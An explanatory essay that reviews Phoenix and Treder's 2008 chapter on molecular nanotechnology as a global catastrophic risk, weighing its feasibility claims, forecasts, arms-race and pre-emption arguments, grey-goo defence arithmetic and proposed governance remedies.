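# Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008)

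## The chapter, its authors and the technology it assumes

"Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk" is chapter 21 of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press in 2008. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder (2008), who wrote the chapter, ran a small non-profit called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They discuss machines that could build almost anything out of simple molecules, including copies of themselves. They argue that this technology would probably lead either to a world war fought with weapons the machines had made or to a global dictatorship, and they think there is a high probability that one or the other will happen before 2100.

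The book's editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, use "global catastrophic risk" for anything that might do serious harm on a global scale, with a rough threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Many of the dangers in the book, such as pandemics and nuclear war, already exist, but the one in this chapter does not. In their introduction, they put the present risk from the technology at virtually zero, because nobody has it, but add that the future risk could be extremely severe. That future risk depends heavily on whether anyone could build the machine, and when.

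Phoenix took a master's degree in computer science at Stanford in 1991, wrote embedded software for six years, and from 2000 worked only on nanotechnology. Treder had managed communications companies and was a writer and speaker. They founded the Center in December 2002. In its launch announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) looked forward to a world that uses nanotechnology widely and holds malicious uses in check through "effective administration". Nobody at the Center drew a salary. The founders told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that they wanted the technology soon and wanted it because it was risky, since they thought the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development.

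Treder was the Center's executive director for six years, according to *Opening Remarks* (2010), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He then became the IEET's full-time managing director. In *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes describes recruiting him. Phoenix was still the Center's director of research in August 2014.

Neither Phoenix nor Treder was a chemist or a neutral observer. The technology the chapter assumes was the idea of K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who first worked it out in detail, and Phoenix had written a paper with him in 2004.

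### Two things called nanotechnology

The word "nanotechnology" covers almost any work on structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Phoenix and Treder divide it into two kinds. They call the kind that already existed "nanoscale technologies", meaning the use of large machines to make tiny, simple materials and components. They think these technologies pose no new global catastrophic risk.

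Phoenix and Treder's reason is that most industrial methods cannot carry detailed instructions down to the nanometre scale, so their products are minuscule, repetitive or random. Computer chips do contain millions of designed nanoscale features, but making them requires masks that are slow and very expensive to produce. Ordinary industry still has to mix ultraviolet-blocking particles into sunscreen, or package the chip that carries a carbon nanotube, and this limits what a nanoscale product can do, for good or harm.

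Phoenix and Treder see some risks in these technologies. Some nanoparticles may be quite toxic, and the Royal Society had already called for immediate research on this in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004). Better laboratory tools might help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon, but they also speed up the defence (laboratories sequenced the SARS virus in six days in 2003), and Phoenix and Treder leave open which effect is larger. Cheaper computers make it easier for a state to watch everyone, but sufficiently powerful computers would probably have arrived without nanotechnology.

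Molecular manufacturing uses nanoscale machines, themselves built by other nanoscale machines, to make complete, larger products by guiding chemical reactions. Later writers mostly call it "atomically precise manufacturing". For Phoenix and Treder, the turning point comes when a general-purpose machine can build a copy of itself. Factories then stop being scarce, because a new one needs blueprints, energy and raw material but hardly any labour.

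### From feedstock to a second factory

Phoenix and Treder have in mind a nanofactory, a box of desktop size or larger. Its feedstock would be a small molecule bought in bulk, though nobody has yet chosen which one. Inside, a molecular tool holds a reactive fragment and brings it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it bonds. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reproduced one of Drexler's designs for such a step. The tool pushes a carbon-bearing fragment into a strained double bond, twists a quarter-turn to break one of the two bonds still holding the carbon to the tool, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind.

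A computer directs each step from a data file. Conveyors carry small parts to bigger positioning devices, which join them into bigger parts, and this repeats until the product is big enough for a person to pick up. The product can itself be a nanofactory if the file describes one.

The factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ tools to meet the targets in Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems* (1992), which are a million operations per second for each device and a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a grantmaker's review of the field, lists these targets. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and each tool could place 10¹⁰ of them in the time allowed, at one atom per operation. The editors' introduction refers to "millions" of tools, but a million tools working at that speed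 would take about 1.6 million years to build the object.

No outside machine could install that many tools. The Center's founders told Cascio that laboratory techniques would produce one very small nanofactory, which would build a bigger one, and the process would repeat many times. A useful nanofactory would therefore be made through self-copying, or something close to it.

Phoenix and Treder give these figures for the mature machine:

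| Quantity | Their figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | a kilogram or more | expectations of Drexler, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle; Phoenix's design study |
| Output | its own weight in a matter of hours | the same |
| Energy | about 200 kWh per kilogram of product | Phoenix's design study |
| Feedstock | a few dollars per kilogram | prices of gases such as acetylene and ammonia |
| Time to copy the factory | days, perhaps hours | Phoenix's design study |
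| Doubling time, with all supporting infrastructure | perhaps as little as a few days | "only speculation", in their own words |

Much of the table is based on Phoenix's work. The design study, "Design of a Primitive Nanofactory", is his 85-page paper on the layout, power, cooling and reliability of a desktop nanofactory. A speaker biography for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* calls it his best-known peer-reviewed paper. The paper is serious work, but layout and cooling matter only if the chemistry at the tip of the tool works, which the critics doubt.

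Phoenix and Treder say the 200 kWh a nanofactory would use per kilogram of product is comparable with the energy needed to refine aluminium. Smelters use roughly 15 kWh per kilogram, so the nanofactory would need more than ten times as much. The comparison therefore depends on their other point, that the product would be far stronger than aluminium and so could be lighter. Even so, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour the energy would cost $20 per kilogram, which is cheap for a finished machine.

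Energy matters more once the factories start to multiply. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day and yields a billion factories in a month. The arithmetic is right, since thirty doublings make 1.07 billion. But a billion one-kilogram factories at 200 kWh each would consume 200 terawatt-hours, about what a mid-sized European country uses in a year. The factories would have to build their own power supply as they multiplied, so the relevant doubling time is that of the factories and their infrastructure together.

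The founders told Cascio that a nanofactory-built solar array could generate as much energy as its construction used in a few days. If that takes four days, each kilogram of array must deliver 50 kWh a day. A square metre of good panel in a sunny place delivers about 1 kWh a day, so the array, including wiring and supports, could weigh no more than 20 grams per square metre, a quarter of the weight of office paper. That may not be absurd with a material as strong as carbon nanotubes, but the claim is still a guess because nanofactories do not exist.

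### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a tool that controlled a reaction atom by atom would need several "fingers" in a space about a nanometre across, and that fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit. He also said they are too sticky, so the atom would cling to the finger that carried it.

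Drexler answered in the exchange that Baum introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. He wrote that nobody had proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, so the tool only has to position the molecule. Enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines) also work without fingers.

Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, or copper. He argued that either the assembler was limited to the materials of living things, or Drexler had a new chemistry in mind and ought to describe it. Drexler replied that a nanofactory contains no enzymes. It uses conveyors and positioning devices to move molecules, instead of the solvents and random motion used in a flask, and prevents most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. With well-chosen reactants,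 he said, each step could run a million times a second as reliably as a digital switch. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another.

In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

The fingers argument fails against what Drexler proposed. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took the exchange as a concession because Smalley had agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. That reading is generous to Drexler's side, since Smalley agreed only for machines that work in liquid, and the nanofactory is dry. The short-list argument is much better, but a short list might be enough if its reactions yield one stiff material and the factory can be made mostly of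 that. Only experiments could settle this, and neither man had any. Phoenix also joined the exchange the following month with a response in the same magazine, *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004).

Heat raises a separate difficulty. A speaker in the *NanoDebate*, a printed discussion that covers Drexler's textbook, explained that Newton's F = ma is a poor guide to biological machines because inertia hardly matters at their scale. The force on a part is a friction coefficient times its velocity, plus a random term from molecules hitting it. Drexler's answer is to build machines that are dry and stiff, and Phoenix and Treder cite a 2004 experiment on graphite in which atomically precise surfaces slid over each other with extremely little friction.

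Drexler's preferred route to stiff machinery begins with soft machines made of biological molecules and working in solution. He told Open Philanthropy that these would not be stiff enough to position small molecules accurately. The soft machines would therefore have to build stiff ones. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought it completely unclear how anyone would do this, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. His objection is probably the most awkward of all, because he also prefers to begin with soft machines.

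Before the chapter appeared, two national bodies had considered whether such machines were possible. The Royal Society, reporting jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, saw no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that they were. Their report had only two pages on the subject, and according to Open Philanthropy those pages seem to concern Drexler's older idea of tiny mobile "assemblers". That idea had also started the fear of "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the biosphere. Phoenix and Treder had already replaced assemblers with a stationary factory.

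According to Open Philanthropy, a 2006 review by the US National Academies, requested by Congress, identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations and recommended funding experiments. But the review concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems might achieve, or their error rates, speed and thermodynamic efficiency. Phoenix and Treder's case depends on assumptions about all four: a range wide enough for general-purpose manufacture, errors so rare that the computer needs no advanced correction software, a product in hours, and energy use of 200 kWh per kilogram.

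The chapter mentions none of this. Its reference list omits Smalley and both official reports, and its reading list says of *Nanosystems* that "no substantial error has yet been found". That is compatible with the committee's finding but leaves out the more important half of it. Phoenix and Treder do often hedge their claims about the technology, with phrases such as "if it reaches its expected potential".

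Open Philanthropy investigated the technology in 2015, partly because serious treatments of global catastrophic risks included it, with this chapter as the example, and partly because governments and philanthropists seemed to be paying it little attention. The investigation was short and relied mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone of MIT. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though Moriarty doubted that it could work for more than a limited range of materials. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether it was feasible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. It also disclosed that the page's author had worked with Drexler and that the page drew heavily on his views.

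### The forecast

In one of their two predictions, Phoenix and Treder wrote that molecular manufacturing might arrive before 2020 if growing recognition of its value led to a programme of $100 million to $1,000 million starting around 2010.

No such programme is known. In the 2014 conversation that GiveWell recorded, Phoenix put relevant spending at about $1 million a year, excluding any secret project. Ten years at that rate comes to $10 million, a tenth of the smallest sum in the forecast. No nanofactory existed by 2020, but this did not test the prediction, which assumed much higher spending.

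Nanotechnology in general was well funded, with more than $1.5 billion in the US federal budget for 2015. Phoenix blamed scepticism, and leaders in the field who feared that talk of danger would cost them their funding. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. Open Philanthropy reports that he estimated about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. Phoenix and Treder had thought that a sum of that order might pay for developing the technology fully.

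Phoenix and Treder's other prediction was unconditional. They expected that "well before 2030" advances in nanoscale technologies and computer modelling would probably make development relatively straightforward and inexpensive, and a delay until 2040 or 2050 did not seem plausible to them. The first half of this prediction now looks poor, because by December 2026 nobody had built a nanofactory and the route to one was neither straightforward nor cheap.

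The component fields exist. Japanese researchers have moved and bonded single silicon atoms since 1994, as the founders reminded Cascio, but with a microscope far larger than anything it assembles. DNA can be designed to fold itself into three-dimensional shapes in solution. Protein design has advanced considerably, and David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But most designed proteins are made by ribosomes borrowed from living cells. These proteins are soft, and researchers have not yet used them to make the transition from soft parts to hard ones that worried Jones.

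Phoenix told GiveWell that hobbyists and academics, given a well-planned start, had a reasonable chance of making a cubic micron of material within five years, using tools that could not yet copy themselves. A cubic micron of diamond would have to double 48 times to reach a kilogram. Before the doubling could begin, Phoenix expected to see nanoscale computers, molecular assembly lines in place of a single robot arm, and new materials that were both strong and conductive enough. He thought the materials were especially likely to cause delay. He said a secret government programme might need as few as ten years in all and might give no warning. The other people Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about how plausible a secret programme was, but they thought that without one, close observers of the field were very unlikely to be surprised.

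Drexler and Phoenix gave the shortest timelines of the five. Phoenix and Treder describe the same pattern in more flattering terms, writing that the nanotechnologists who have studied molecular manufacturing most closely tend to expect it soonest. These experts may know more, but people who expect little from a technology also seldom spend years studying it, so the pattern would appear even if the experts had no special insight.

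The claim about 2040 remains open. It matters more than the missed date because Phoenix and Treder conceded that molecular manufacturing "would not have as much impact" if it came as late as 2040 or 2050, since other technologies would by then have achieved many of its strengths.

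## Why the authors expected an unstable arms race

Phoenix and Treder name six dangers that molecular manufacturing could bring: global war, economic and social disruption, destructive global governance, radically enhanced intelligences, environmental degradation, and ecophagy, the technical name for grey goo. They place war and dictatorship "well above the others". *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a short abstract by Treder and Phoenix on the same subject, also begins its list with a fast-moving arms race that leads to global war.

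### Why grey goo ranks so low

Many readers in 2008 would have expected the chapter to rank grey goo as the top risk. Drexler had warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

Phoenix and Treder think runaway replicators could not arise by accident. A stationary nanofactory would be far more efficient than the free-moving assemblers that first raised this fear. To survive in the wild, a replicator would have to move about, find raw material, turn it into feedstock and power, and carry a computer large enough to hold its own blueprint. A nanofactory can do almost none of this, and its makers have no reason to add these abilities. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, also thought an accident highly unlikely, because designing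 a machine able to digest living things of every kind would take long and deliberate effort.

Phoenix and Treder think irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects or blackmailers might deliberately build a runaway self-replicating machine. They see no commercial value in such a machine, no significant military value and only limited value for terrorists. They admit that cleaning up an outbreak might be impossible even with molecular manufacturing.

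Phoenix and Treder offer one reassurance, that the defenders' robots would not have to multiply as the replicators do. A cleanup robot spends most of its time searching, and it finds replicators faster when there are more of them. A constant number of robots should therefore remove about the same fraction of the replicators in a given time, whatever the size of the outbreak.

A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose R replicators, evenly mixed through a volume V, double in every period τ, while D cleanup robots each search a volume v per second. The replicators add R × ln 2/τ to their number each second, and the robots remove D × v × R/V. Net growth is therefore

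R × (ln 2/τ − Dv/V).

R does not appear inside the bracket, so a fleet that can shrink a small outbreak can also shrink a large one. The outbreak shrinks only if the bracket is negative. If there are too few robots, the outbreak still grows exponentially, but more slowly.

The claim also fails if destroying a replicator takes longer than finding one. Suppose the replicators double every 1,000 seconds and each robot needs ten seconds to destroy one. A billion robots can then destroy at most 100 million replicators a second, however densely packed the replicators are. Once there are more than about 144 billion replicators, they multiply faster than the robots can destroy them, and the fleet has to grow with them.

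According to Freitas, the defenders' total mass must be at least the replicators' mass multiplied by the time needed to find and destroy one replicator, divided by the time a replicator needs to copy itself. When searching takes most of the time, a denser outbreak shortens the search in proportion, so the required mass of defenders stays the same. When disposal takes most of the time, the required mass grows with the outbreak.

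Even a fleet of constant size could be enormous. In one of Freitas's scenarios, solar-powered replicators fill the air, and the sky goes from 1% of complete opacity to fully dark in only three and a half hours. His defence is 88,000 tonnes of non-replicating robots, released from a million sites, which would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about a day. The robots could arrive late and still succeed, because the replicators would by then be shading each other and could no longer multiply exponentially. But somebody would have to build the fleet beforehand. Freitas and Merkle (2004) likewise conclude in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort.

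Grey goo therefore remains possible, but few people would want to make it. Nearly every state wants weapons.

### From cheap weapons to war

Phoenix and Treder knew of no detailed published study of nano-built weapons, so they reasoned from what the factories should be able to make. Stronger materials would improve almost every existing weapon. Smaller computers and motors would let weapons act more independently, and the factories could make them in huge numbers. One of their examples is an uncrewed aircraft carrying thousands of much smaller ones, some weighing less than a gram, which scatter and look for targets together. They thought a briefcase full of weapons could plausibly kill a large percentage of the unprotected people in a stadium.

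They also acknowledge that software might slow this down. They expect it to take most of the development effort, because pasting a motor into a design file is much easier than getting a robot to use it properly in the real world. This concession is important because factories that double every few days can mass-produce only weapons that somebody has already designed.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided full-scale war partly through mutually assured destruction (MAD), a stand-off in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other. Phoenix and Treder give three reasons why it might not work again:

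- The Cold War had only two main players, and their stand-off was comparatively stable once they were roughly equal. Many countries could join a race in nano-built weapons.
- Nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and relatively easy to track. A "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, and could then build larger ones.
- The balance of power could shift so quickly that nobody would trust it. This might make governments cautious, but it might also tempt them to attack before a rival pulled ahead.

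Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, argued that it would be nearly impossible to know how much war-making capacity a neighbour might soon have. That would be a serious problem for mutually assured destruction (MAD), which works only if each side believes the other can still hit back.

The comparison may overstate how stable the Cold War was. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, writes that the American military spent the 1950s ready to deliver a massive first strike if war looked inevitable. In 1962, thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test, the Cuban missile crisis came within a few accidents or bad decisions of nuclear war. Gubrud says both sides accepted MAD only around then. The two countries barely avoided nuclear war before that, even though their weapons programmes were slow and visible. A race in nano-built weapons might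 leave rivals much less time to accept MAD.

Trade might also do less to prevent war. Phoenix and Treder note that countries rarely attack their trading partners, but a country with nanofactories could make nearly all its own goods from local materials. It might still trade in designs, but these are so easy to copy that disputes over theft could follow. Gubrud had made a similar argument in 1997, adding that trade would decline just as the new machines opened the oceans, space and Antarctica to rival claims.

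Treder's argument that countries would have less reason to stay on good terms if they didn't need each other's goods is not very strong. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other in 1913 and were at war a year later, so trade may protect against war less than Phoenix and Treder suppose. Self-sufficiency would also remove some reasons to fight, such as the need for imported oil, which Treder himself imagines America doing without.

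War might also do less damage to the winner. At present, a country may profit more from trading with an intact neighbour than from owning a ruined one. Phoenix and Treder think cheap manufacturing could let a victor rebuild quickly, and that remote-controlled robots, from a few grams to many tonnes, could occupy territory without risking its soldiers. They do not expect such wars to be humane, since these weapons could still reach the other side's civilians. However, manufacturing could replace only buildings and machines, so the prospect of rebuilding would do little to reassure a government that expects to lose the people of a city.

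Finally, Phoenix and Treder fear that autonomous forces operating among each other, with very short reaction times, might accidentally escalate to war. They cite a 2006 book by Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, for their claim that the arms race would be unstable at several points. Altmann (2005) explains in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* that when a side fears a surprise attack could succeed against it, it comes under pressure to attack first. Armed autonomous systems at close range increase this pressure, because each must react almost at once and may mistake an ordinary movement, or an error in a warning system, for an attack.

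Very small robots would be worse, because one side could send them into the other's territory before any fighting began, and a defender who found a few could hardly tell whether they were there to spy or to attack. A review of Altmann's book from the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics & Society mentions a related worry, that sensors too small to detect could make targeting so accurate that the victim could not counter-attack.

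In his 2005 report, Altmann sets molecular manufacturing aside and considers mainly less exotic nanotechnology. His analysis therefore supports the fear of accidental war even if nobody ever builds a nanofactory, but it does not support the claim that factories would multiply fast enough to make a short lead decisive.

### The case for striking first

That claim carries most of the weight in Phoenix and Treder's argument about pre-emptive strikes, which runs as follows:

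1. Nanofactories could multiply so quickly that a lead of even a few months might be decisive.
2. The leader therefore has every incentive to take the technology away from everyone else before they catch up.
3. If all the competitors accept this reasoning, then any of them that develops the technology and has not come under attack can conclude that it is first.
4. Its lead will not last, so it has a reason to strike immediately.

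How much a lead is worth depends on the doubling time. Phoenix and Treder do not work out an example, but the sum is simple. Suppose one side has its first one-kilogram nanofactory 90 days before its rival:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 90 days | Factories when the rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| 10 days | 9 | 512 |
| 30 days | 3 | 8 |

A three-month lead is overwhelming in the top row, but in the bottom row it produces only eight desktop factories, which would not be enough to conquer anyone. The top row depends on Phoenix and Treder's speculative doubling time of a few days, so the claim that a few months could be decisive is also speculative.

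Energy may run out before the billionth factory is built. At 200 kWh each, a billion factories need about 200 terawatt-hours, half of it in the last three days. That half is roughly two-fifths of all the electricity the world generates in three days. Getting it from sunlight, at about 1 kWh per square metre a day, would take some 36,000 square kilometres of solar panels, an area larger than Belgium.

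Most countries would be limited by their energy supply much sooner. A country that could spare ten gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations, could make 1,200 tonnes of product a day, however many factories it had. A rival with the same power supply would reach that rate 90 days later. The leader would then be ahead by 90 days' production, or 108,000 tonnes, about the weight of a large aircraft carrier. That lead could still be dangerous, since it would be enough material for a hundred billion one-gram flying robots. But the rival would no longer be a billion times weaker, and it might have a nuclear arsenal.

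The energy that production needs also makes it harder to hide. A single starter factory could be almost anywhere, but satellites would detect a new solar farm the size of Belgium, and even a smaller programme would give off a great deal of heat. Phoenix and Treder's warning about concealment therefore applies best to a programme that is still too small to be dangerous.

### How well the argument holds up

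The weakest step is the inference that no rival is ahead because none has attacked. It assumes that a rival who was ahead would have known whom to attack. But Phoenix and Treder's case against MAD includes the claim that production is easy to hide, and if it is, the leader may have failed to find the others. The leader might also still be building its arsenal, or be afraid of nuclear retaliation.

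Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is ahead of it. If a rival in the lead would have attacked with 90% probability, the absence of an attack lowers that chance to 9%. If the rival would have found and attacked this government with only 20% probability, the chance is still 44%. A government that struck because it had not been attacked might well start a war with a stronger rival. Secrecy would also make its strike less likely to work, since it could not be sure of hitting every factory.

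Hidden production could still cause a race, because a government that cannot see what its rivals are building may build as fast as it can in case they are doing the same. But this differs from the danger in the pre-emption argument, where the leader strikes because it is confident of being first.

Gubrud doubted that anyone would gain a decisive lead. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to be the front runners, with Russia, China, India, Israel and others also in the race. Being early would be very expensive, so even a country that made an all-out effort would gain a few years at most. He thought it more likely that several would develop the technology at about the same time.

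Phoenix and Treder reply only that this is unclear. They could have said more, since they estimate that a few months may be enough and Gubrud allows a few years. His better argument is that a leader would probably not use its advantage, because nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the new technology was very refined. He doubts that politicians would dare to attack a country with a large arsenal.

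Phoenix and Treder cite Gubrud as a dissenter, but he was at least as pessimistic as they are about the arms race itself. He doubted that there would be a clear leader, yet he thought that rough equals would be unstable too. A country that started its build-up one replicator generation late would have about half its rival's forces, and even a few-to-one advantage might make a surprise attack look safe. He envisaged machines that could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, but even with a three-day doubling time, a country that started a week late would face odds of five to one. Where rival forces mingled, in the oceans or in orbit, he expected the advantage of shooting first to grow as the machines became more numerous and the distances between them shrank.

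Umbrello and Baum (2018) challenge the expectation of an unstable arms race most directly, in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*. They point out that only ten of the world's 200 or so countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and that only two of those raced without limit. They say that chemical and biological weapons led to no comparable race, and that states' continual improvements to their armed forces generally do not cause wars.

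In discussing mutually assured destruction, Phoenix and Treder point out that nuclear weapons are costly, slow to build and relatively easy to trace. The restraint of the 190 countries that have gone without them is therefore weak evidence of what those countries would do with a weapons factory that was cheap and easy to hide. Chemical weapons are a better test because they are much cheaper. Most states have done without them, but most also have limited use for poison gas, whereas molecular manufacturing would improve the guns, aircraft and sensors that almost every army already has. Altmann found motives for an arms race in practically every military use of nanotechnology he examined. He also thought that the United States, which was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, was probably racing with itself.

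Umbrello and Baum expect states to use the technology mainly for precise weapons with low explosive yields, because most states already want these. If such weapons became cheap, nuclear powers might feel able to give up some of their warheads, which would reduce the risk of nuclear winter. They concede that states are more likely to use precise weapons than nuclear ones. They worry more about terrorists and rogue states, which could build powerful arsenals small enough to conceal, though better sensors might help others find these arsenals. On balance, they tentatively expect the military effects to be beneficial.

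An arms race may be stable if the technology spreads at the pace of earlier military improvements, which gave rivals years to respond. Phoenix and Treder describe a world in which rivals would have to respond within weeks. Historical arms races are poor evidence about that world, but nobody has shown that nanofactories could multiply fast enough to create it.

In their conclusion, Phoenix and Treder ask for careful scrutiny of the claim that the race would be unstable, because if people accept it and it is wrong, it "may lead to unnecessary and destructive attempts at pre-emption". By their own reasoning, a government that believes its rivals have accepted the case for striking first has a reason to strike before they do, even if the case is mistaken.

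## How the authors hoped to avoid both war and dictatorship

In their chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's book, Phoenix and Treder consider war and dictatorship closely related, and warn that "attempts to prevent one may lead to the other". In the dilemma they describe, a single power strong enough to disarm everyone else could stop an arms race, but it could also oppress everyone else. Without such a power, many governments can build nanofactories, and the arms race returns.

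### Why governments would want control

The owner of an unrestricted nanofactory could make any weapon the factory had a design for, without needing any skill. For a large weapon, the owner would build a bigger factory first. Phoenix and Treder expect most governments to want to keep such machines away from their own citizens and from hostile populations abroad. Governments would also fear each other. If they thought an arms race would be unstable, they would want to disarm their rivals, which would require a power able to impose its policy on every nation.

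Phoenix and Treder also argue that, unless adequate defences exist, as few people as possible should have the weapons, because they think the chance that at least one powerful owner is insane is "not small". If each owner had an independent 1% chance of starting a catastrophe, the chance that somebody would start one would be about 10% with ten owners, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand. Restriction therefore helps only if it keeps the number of owners very low. The Center's founders had similarly told Cascio in 2006 that they saw a substantial danger of disaster even if only a thousand people or groups had the technology, and that they were not certain a million or a billion would make it much worse.

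Phoenix and Treder saw four routes to global government. The leader in an arms race might strike first. One side might win a more even, and presumably more destructive, war. International bodies might gradually take over decisions from national governments. They thought this was already happening in some respects and did not consider it catastrophically risky in itself. Finally, governments might deliberately set up an arms-control regime. The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

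Global government could go wrong by being too strong or by failing. A dictatorship would have the means to commit genocide, and Phoenix and Treder regard even permanent "humane" subjugation as a terminal catastrophe. A milder regime might still hold humanity back, for example by restricting access to space so tightly that nobody could settle there. A badly planned attempt to keep the world safe and unchanging might cause instability and a backlash, which could be worse because, after years of restriction, few people would have experience dealing with hostile uses of nanotechnology.

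### How much defence would cost

Phoenix and Treder give about two pages to remedies and call them preliminary. Which remedies could work depends on the offence-defence balance, the cost of an attack compared with the cost of defending against it. If defence is fairly cheap, many states could coexist even if some were unreliable, and their defences would also limit the harm from private misuse. If defence costs much more than attack, there will be a strong temptation to concentrate power.

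If half a tonne of defending robots could stop a tonne of attacking ones, a country could hold off two rivals of its own size at once. If it took ten tonnes, a country would be safe only if it outproduced each rival ten to one. Two countries cannot both outproduce each other, so at most one could be safe. The rest would have to rely on the threat of retaliation, and Phoenix and Treder doubt that mutually assured destruction would work.

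In 2008 Phoenix and Treder left open whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence. In August 2014 Phoenix told GiveWell that the scale, quantity and variety of possible weapons would make nanofactories much easier to attack with than to defend against. This was an educated guess, since nobody had built the weapons or the defences. In 2015, Open Philanthropy was still asking whether some inherently defensive technology could neutralise such weapons.

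A policy that suits one answer may be harmful under the other. The Center similarly warned with *Nano Tomorrows*, its own set of imagined futures, that a response that looks robust in one may be dangerous in another.

### The proposed remedies

If attacking takes few resources, the obvious remedy is a new institution that holds centralised global power without becoming oppressive. With far more force than any country, it might stop small wars before they grew. Phoenix and Treder do not explain what would keep the institution from becoming oppressive, which is the hardest part of the problem. They admit that the idea has serious practical problems, and observe elsewhere that even powerful governments struggle to prevent local conflicts and civil wars.

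Phoenix and Treder also suggest designing "safe and predictable versions of today's untrustworthy institutions" and moving to those. This could leave power divided among many governments, so that none could oppress the whole world. But nearly all of them would have to reform. If attack is easy, one unreformed government with nanofactories could do enormous harm. If defence is easy, the world can put up with a few bad governments, so the plan is more likely to work but also less urgent.

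A more modest proposal is a research organisation that develops only defences and shares its work with everyone. Countries could then protect themselves without doing intensive military research, and the organisation might employ some scientists who would otherwise have designed weapons. Phoenix and Treder hope that complete openness would make people trust the organisation, and that broad support would protect it from sabotage. They concede that this openness is unusual in military or commercial work.

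This is probably Phoenix and Treder's most useful proposal, because it tries to change the offence-defence balance without needing a world government. But an attacker could read the published designs and look for weaknesses. Researchers would also have to understand an attack to test a defence against it, and what they learned might help an attacker. If attack is still ten times cheaper than defence after their work, the organisation will have helped but not solved the problem.

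Phoenix and Treder suggest that civilians assemble products from ready-made blocks about a micron across, which a nanofactory would make. Assembling the blocks would be faster and use less energy than making them, and product designers would not have to think about nanoscale physics. The makers could leave especially dangerous capabilities out of the blocks.

The idea came from Phoenix and Treder's earlier paper, *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), which proposed blocks 1,000 atoms on a side, or about a billion atoms each. A block could hold a tiny motor or a computer. As long as no block could carry out chemical reactions by positioning molecules, nobody could use the blocks to build a new kind of nanofactory.

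That would not stop people from building weapons, since a small armed drone needs motors and computers but no molecular tools. In 2003 Phoenix and Treder therefore also wanted to control the factories. Each would need a central controller's permission before making anything, and would accept only designs with the right cryptographic signature. A factory would report any attempt to open it, and could permanently disable itself if someone disconnected it. They thought this control could be "virtually unbreakable". It would have to be, because anyone who broke it once could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies.

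The controller would also track every factory's location and could veto every product, powers a dictator would want. In 2008 Phoenix and Treder kept the blocks among their remedies but left out the controller. Blocks alone would not restrain governments, which would presumably keep unrestricted factories for themselves.

### Could inspectors find a nanofactory?

The IAEA is not a very good model for controlling nanofactories. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and inspectors can check how much of either a country has. Nanofactories would need no comparable material. Their feedstock would be a cheap bulk chemical, and their blueprints would be computer files.

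Production needs power, however, and inspectors could look for that. Phoenix and Treder do not calculate how much, but it follows from their estimate of 200 kWh per kilogram. The last column assumes that a square metre of solar panel delivers 1 kWh a day.

| Output | Average power | Solar panels, if off the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne a day | about 8 MW | 200,000 square metres |
| 1 kilogram a day | about 8 kW | 200 square metres |

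An inspector might notice a power draw of 8 MW, enough for several thousand homes, but could easily miss 8 kW, about what an electric shower uses. Even 8 MW would prove little, since a small data centre can use as much. Phoenix and Treder also think nanofactories might build their own solar collectors, so their power use wouldn't register on the grid's meters. The 20 hectares of new panels needed for 8 MW would still be visible by satellite, but the 200 square metres needed for 8 kW would fit on the roof of a large barn.

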